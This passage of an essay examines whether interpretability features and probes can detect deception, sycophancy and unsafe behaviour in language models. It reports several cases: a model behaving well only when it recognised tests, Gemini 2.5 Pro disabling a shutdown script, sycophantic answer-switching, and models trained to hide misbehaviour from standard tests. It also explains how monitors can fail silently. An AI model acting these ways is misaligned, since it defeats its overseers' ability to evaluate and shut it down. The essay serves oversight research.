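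Even in later layers, the direction depended on the task. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about whether these statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the new truth direction was also almost perpendicular to the old one. Poulis and colleagues caution that their harder statements were also longer, which could explain some of the failures, and that larger models may behave differently.

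In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of true and false statements, about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophantic. A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that the model has truth directions of varying generality, some that work for a single subject and others that work for many.

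These directions rank differently on two of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, uniformity and use. The general direction does well on uniformity, but steering along it made the model's performance slightly worse. Directions specific to one subject do badly on uniformity by design, but they do better on use, since steering along them made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A developer who called the general direction "what the model believes" might be describing something the model doesn't rely on when it answers.

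The other kind of lying in the study shows how a definition can affect a result. Ying and colleagues placed ready-made true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since a user would then expect falsehoods, the researchers counted the *true* statements as lies. Under the definition of lying, those statements are not lies.

A probe trained on these examples scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. If the researchers had counted the false statements as lies instead, the same training would have produced the opposite direction and a score of 0.72. But relabelling would not help a probe trained on ordinary truths, whose score on the dishonest-person statements would go from about 0.55 to about 0.45, still close to chance.

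### Sycophancy as a lie, a change of mind or a trait

To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions. They then asked the same questions again, adding an invented biography of an expert user, such as one with a doctorate in mathematics, who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's.

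However, an expert's opinion is often a good reason to change one's mind. If the model had come to believe the user's answer, it was sincere, and a detector based on the lying definition should not flag the response. A developer could test this by giving the model another problem that depends on the answer but on which the user has expressed no view. If the model solved it using its original answer, that would suggest it had only been humouring the user.

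A probe trained on the sycophantic examples detected them almost perfectly, so the model's activations differ when it responds sycophantically. But they could also differ when the model sincerely defers to an expert. Barez and colleagues urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods grows during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues suggest this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The drop could mean that chat models represent sycophantic lies differently from other lies, or that they more often come to believe what users tell them.

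Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers observes that a model can be sycophantic without activating, or even having, a concept of sycophancy. He considers sycophancy more like a character trait than a concept. For example, a courtier may praise every poem the king writes without thinking of himself as a flatterer. Someone can also think about flattery without being a flatterer, as a historian of courtiers might.

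A developer can test whether a "sycophancy" feature tracks the topic of flattery or the model's own flattery. She asks the model to summarise an article about courtiers, then to comment on a bad poem by a user who is clearly proud of it. If the feature is active during the summary but not when the model lavishes praise on the poem, it tracks the topic and won't detect the behaviour. A similar mismatch may explain why features labeled "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while models lied in a game, since people and models write such labels after reading passages *about* deception.

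Suppose instead that the concept of deception is active while a model talks to a customer. This still doesn't show what attitude the model has, as in Chalmers's example of killing and humans. The model might believe that the customer is deceiving it, have the goal of deceiving the customer, or suppose for the sake of argument that a previous owner lied. It might also be translating the word "deception". Only the goal would be evidence of deception under the intent definition, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious that sparse autoencoders can identify goals.

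### Choosing one definition or reporting several

A developer can respond to these disputes by choosing a working definition that suits her purpose. Smith and colleagues, for example, focus on strategic deception. They accept that one could call a chatbot's flattery deceptive, but they exclude it because developers can measure flattery in a model's outputs and reduce it with ordinary training. A strategically deceptive model might get around such measures, so a detector would be more valuable for strategic deception.

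The drawback is that the result holds only for the chosen definition, but people may apply it more widely because of the word "deception". If the car dealer's developer had adopted the lying definition, she could truthfully report that her detector had found no deception in a conversation where the model hid a crash by mentioning an inspection. She may also be tempted to choose a definition because it is easy to test. She can reduce both risks by choosing the definition before she sees any results and including it in the label, for example "says what it represents as false".

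Alternatively, she can report results under each theory. Chalmers's view of belief supports this. He thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which one is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. If the same is true of deception, separate results for each notion would leave less to argue about.

But this approach takes more work, because someone has to label every example under every definition, and reliable labeling may be impossible for the intent definition. Readers also get several scores and can quote whichever they like best. And if the developer wants to use the feature as an alarm, she still has to choose which outputs should set it off.

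Reporting how often the feature activates on each kind of output may be more useful. In the made-up example, the rates were 90% for lies, 80% for misleading truths, 10% for role-plays and 5% for mistakes. The definitions differ in which of these they count as deception, but with these rates readers can work out the precision and recall for the definition they accept, and adjust for how common each kind of output is in practice.

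The developer can do some of the sorting by circumstances she controls, such as what the records said and whether the customer had asked for a scene. But she can't tell from these whether the model mentioned the inspection to hide the crash or merely because it seemed relevant. To find out, she would need a test like the one with the customer who has already read the crash report.

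## Deciding how much understanding a use requires

The car dealer's developer might object that she doesn't need to settle any of this. She wants an alarm that goes off when the model misleads a customer. If a feature does that reliably, she may see no reason to spend months on theories of deception or on tracing the feature's connections.

### Practical success as the standard

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, a definition that suits her. Researchers get this knowledge by breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do and checking the descriptions. On this definition, a theory of deception matters only if it helps her predict or achieve something. But if she stumbles on a setting that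 stops the model lying and has no idea what the setting does inside the model, she has reached a practical goal without understanding the model.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the safety problems it expects later. It will use any method that works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

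The team's main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests. They didn't need a sparse autoencoder either, since researchers can find such a direction by taking the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

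Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to find a feature for self-preservation or develop a theory of it.

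Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. Barez and colleagues contrast this with ambitious interpretability, whose supporters want a complete account of a model's mechanisms because a partial one can't rule out hidden failures.

The pragmatic standard is closer to the weak version of the theory requirement than it looks. For research that aims at understanding, the DeepMind team accepts a proxy task as simple as using one's hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do. The weak version also requires correct predictions, but the developer must derive them from what she knows about the property.

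### A good record and a change of conditions

This addition matters when conditions change after a feature has worked well. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy case with three variables. In the training data, the first occurs with the second and the second occurs with the third, but the first and third never occur together. A probe for the first variable can do well on this data by relying on the other two, then fail when the first and third occur together.

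For example, suppose every conversation the developer has tested contains either a lie or an apology, but never both. A probe for lies can be right every time just by checking that there is no apology. It will then miss the lie when the model lies and apologises in the same conversation.

Similar things happen with real models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed poorly on long inputs and on conversations with many turns. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

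A feature's record of past success doesn't show which changes in conditions could make it fail. Suppose the developer knows that her feature responds to a conflict between the dealer's records and the model's answer. She has some reason to expect it to work in German, and to worry about conversations in which the model never sees the records. If she knows only that the feature has worked so far, she has to test each new case.

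CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, say that ordinary reliability tests could not have revealed this in advance. But researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and anyone who knew about them could easily explain the mistake and predict others like it.

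A pragmatist could reply that a tester with enough imagination would have tried a label too, and that theories also fail. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built from interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. They mostly didn't, although a later study of personal information found a partial exception. This is a fair warning against trusting a feature because its label is readable. But the developer needs to know why the feature should keep tracking the property, and a readable label doesn't explain that.

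She could also watch for the change itself. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can detect small shifts in prompts that worsen the model's performance. An alarm could therefore warn her when conversations no longer resemble the ones she tested. She would then know to stop relying on the record, but not whether the feature still worked. She can find that out by testing if she can collect examples of the new conditions. Otherwise, only a theory gives her a reason to expect one result over another.

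### Monitoring and steering

A developer who wants to use a feature to monitor a model needs to know how the feature performs on the conversations the model will have in deployment. Suppose 100 of a million daily conversations contain a lie. If the feature catches 90% of these and goes off by mistake in 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which 90 are real. That may be good enough if a slower check can separate the real alarms from the false ones.

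She needs enough theory to think of kinds of lie that her tests left out, such as a false answer that the model gives by quoting someone else, but she doesn't need to explain why anyone lies. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors can fail silently, since a feature that has stopped tracking its property doesn't produce an error message. If she learns about a lie some other way, perhaps from a customer's complaint, and can't explain why the feature stayed inactive, that is a sign that her understanding was too limited. She can check for this early by planting known lies among the conversations.

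Steering depends more on what a feature does than on when it is active. The DeepMind team mentions that the test-awareness direction in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment might also have contained something related to misalignment. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, though the team doubts that this happened. One way to check would be to steer the model in the same way when it already takes a situation to be real. If the direction concerned only tests, the model's behaviour should hardly change.

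Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital. The user says it was probably stress, and the chatbot agrees. Steering against sycophancy should make it stand by its advice. But another user might reply that she had just given blood and that a nurse had warned her she might faint. A good doctor would take this into account. If the steered chatbot only repeats its advice, the developer has suppressed its responses to relevant new information as well as its sycophancy.

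A side effect like this is a sign that she knew too little about the feature's role, and so is the absence of an effect where there should be one. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

### Finding a fault and claiming safety

A developer looking for a fault in training can start with very little theory, because she can test her diagnosis by repairing the fault. Barez and colleagues describe features associated with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. These features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. They also describe a method for tracing the concepts that features represent back to influential training examples.

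At this stage the feature only has to help the developer decide where to look. She can then remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour stops. If the feature becomes inactive but the behaviour continues, she has found a side effect of the fault rather than its cause. She shouldn't just train the model to keep the feature inactive, because the model might learn to misbehave without it.

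Citing a feature as evidence that a model is safe requires the most understanding. A feature's activity can help show that something is wrong, but its inactivity shows that nothing is wrong only if everything that could go wrong would have activated it. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. That conclusion could be wrong, because a feature with a harmless label might still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the team searched, for example by reporting that it found no deception circuit among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores.

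Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Two research teams gave rival accounts of the same kind of small network, and a third team found gaps in both. The strong version of the theory requirement is most plausible for claims that a model is safe, because the developer has to explain why the model wouldn't deceive people in a way she hasn't examined.

Looking inside a model can still add to what tests of behaviour show. Researchers have deliberately trained models to hide bad behaviour from standard tests, and others have detected it from the models' activations. Researchers can also plant a problem to test whether a method catches it. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it without telling them what it was. The DeepMind team admires this study but notes that the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text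 search could account for much of their success.

A developer doesn't understand a model's features well enough to claim the model is safe if she can't describe any result that would have led her to call it unsafe. Her understanding was also insufficient if the model later misbehaves while all the features she cited are inactive.

### Who has to understand

Checking the labels in Claude 3 Sonnet's 34-million-feature dictionary at a minute each would take one person about 280 years of full-time work, so developers leave most labelling to other models. This makes errors harder to notice, because a single labelling model can repeat the same mistake throughout a dictionary, while different people tend to make different mistakes. Barez and colleagues also worry that researchers will trust the results because they look thorough.

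As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. For this dictionary, that would still take one person about 14 years. A random sample of 400 would give an estimate of the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points, but it wouldn't identify most of the wrong ones. They also recommend testing the labelling model on features that people already understand and on features built to fool it.

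People can also share the work of understanding a feature. Suppose a linguist knows about ergative case, an engineer knows how the model splits Basque words into tokens, and the developer knows what happens when she steers feature 2,041. A colleague asks whether the feature will activate on a new sentence. After talking for five minutes, they give the right answer, which none of them could have reached alone. On Sharkey and colleagues' definition, it seems natural to say that the team understands the feature.

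But they have to combine what they know. If each of them writes a page and files it, the three pages may contain everything needed to work out the answer without anyone having done so. The linguist may not know that the model separates the ergative ending from the noun, and the engineer may not know that the ending matters. Someone may also need the team's understanding when the team isn't available, such as when an alarm goes off at night and one person has to decide what to do.

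Suppose a language model takes the linguist's place and writes a ten-page summary of the feature, which the developer reads and accepts. If the model is reliable, she can gain knowledge from its testimony, just as she can learn from a weather forecast that rain is likely. But, as with the linguist's answers, she doesn't understand the feature until she can work out the next case herself.

She and the language model could perhaps understand the feature as a team well enough for everyday predictions. But if the model belongs to the same family as the one she is studying, its reliability may be part of what she is trying to establish. She can check a linguist's claims against other linguists, but other language models may share this model's mistakes.

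She can accept a label on testimony, without working through the explanation, when the label only helps her choose which features to study next. When a decision to release a model depends on a few features, at least one person who can stop the release should be able to answer new questions about them without asking the model that wrote the explanations.

### Whether a large model has understandable parts

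Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule of air, and large AI models are complex systems too, with countless weak connections between their parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that these models are too large to explain briefly. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

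The argument from size is weaker when the developer wants to explain only one feature, not the whole model. A short explanation can also cover a lot, as one line of trigonometry did for the addition network, but nobody has such a formula for a commercial language model.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The DeepMind team thinks that networks have some legible structure behind their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the long tail. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to claim that a model is safe, though it may not matter much to one looking for a fault in training.

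Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, which are patterns across many neurons, and adjust them directly. The features in a sparse autoencoder are also patterns across many neurons, so the dispute is largely about whether researchers should trace how the patterns work together. Kästner and Crook think they should, though they accept that this is slow and laborious. They compare large networks to organisms, which biologists study by finding out what the parts do and how they are organised. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. Even those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

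The strong feature hypothesis, a more demanding view of features, holds that everything a model computes consists of features acting on one another, and that each feature has its own direction and makes sense by itself. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and developers could check its safety by going through the catalogue. There is good evidence that models represent many properties as directions, but it doesn't show that they represent everything that way.

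There are several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features would describe this, but a larger autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This list would be longer and would hide how the model combines colours with shapes. A model might also count how many times it had repeated a step in a calculation. A feature for this count would match nothing in the text, so nobody could label it without knowing the calculation. Even in the addition network, finding a number's position on a circle requires two directions together.

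A model can also act on something it doesn't explicitly represent, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Styles of Mental Representation*. AlphaZero may prefer one chess move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reason for its choice need not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing that goal.

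Developers can do a lot without the strong hypothesis. If a feature doesn't make sense alone, they can study the group it works with. If a model represents a property as a direction, they can monitor or steer it without assuming that every other property works the same way. But they can't prove a model safe by checking a list of features if some of its behaviour doesn't depend on any single feature.

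For example, the car dealer's model might learn many small habits because they lead to sales. It might mention the inspection early, answer questions about crashes briefly and move quickly to the price. Together these habits could regularly mislead customers without the model having a feature for deception, so an alarm based on such a feature would never go off.
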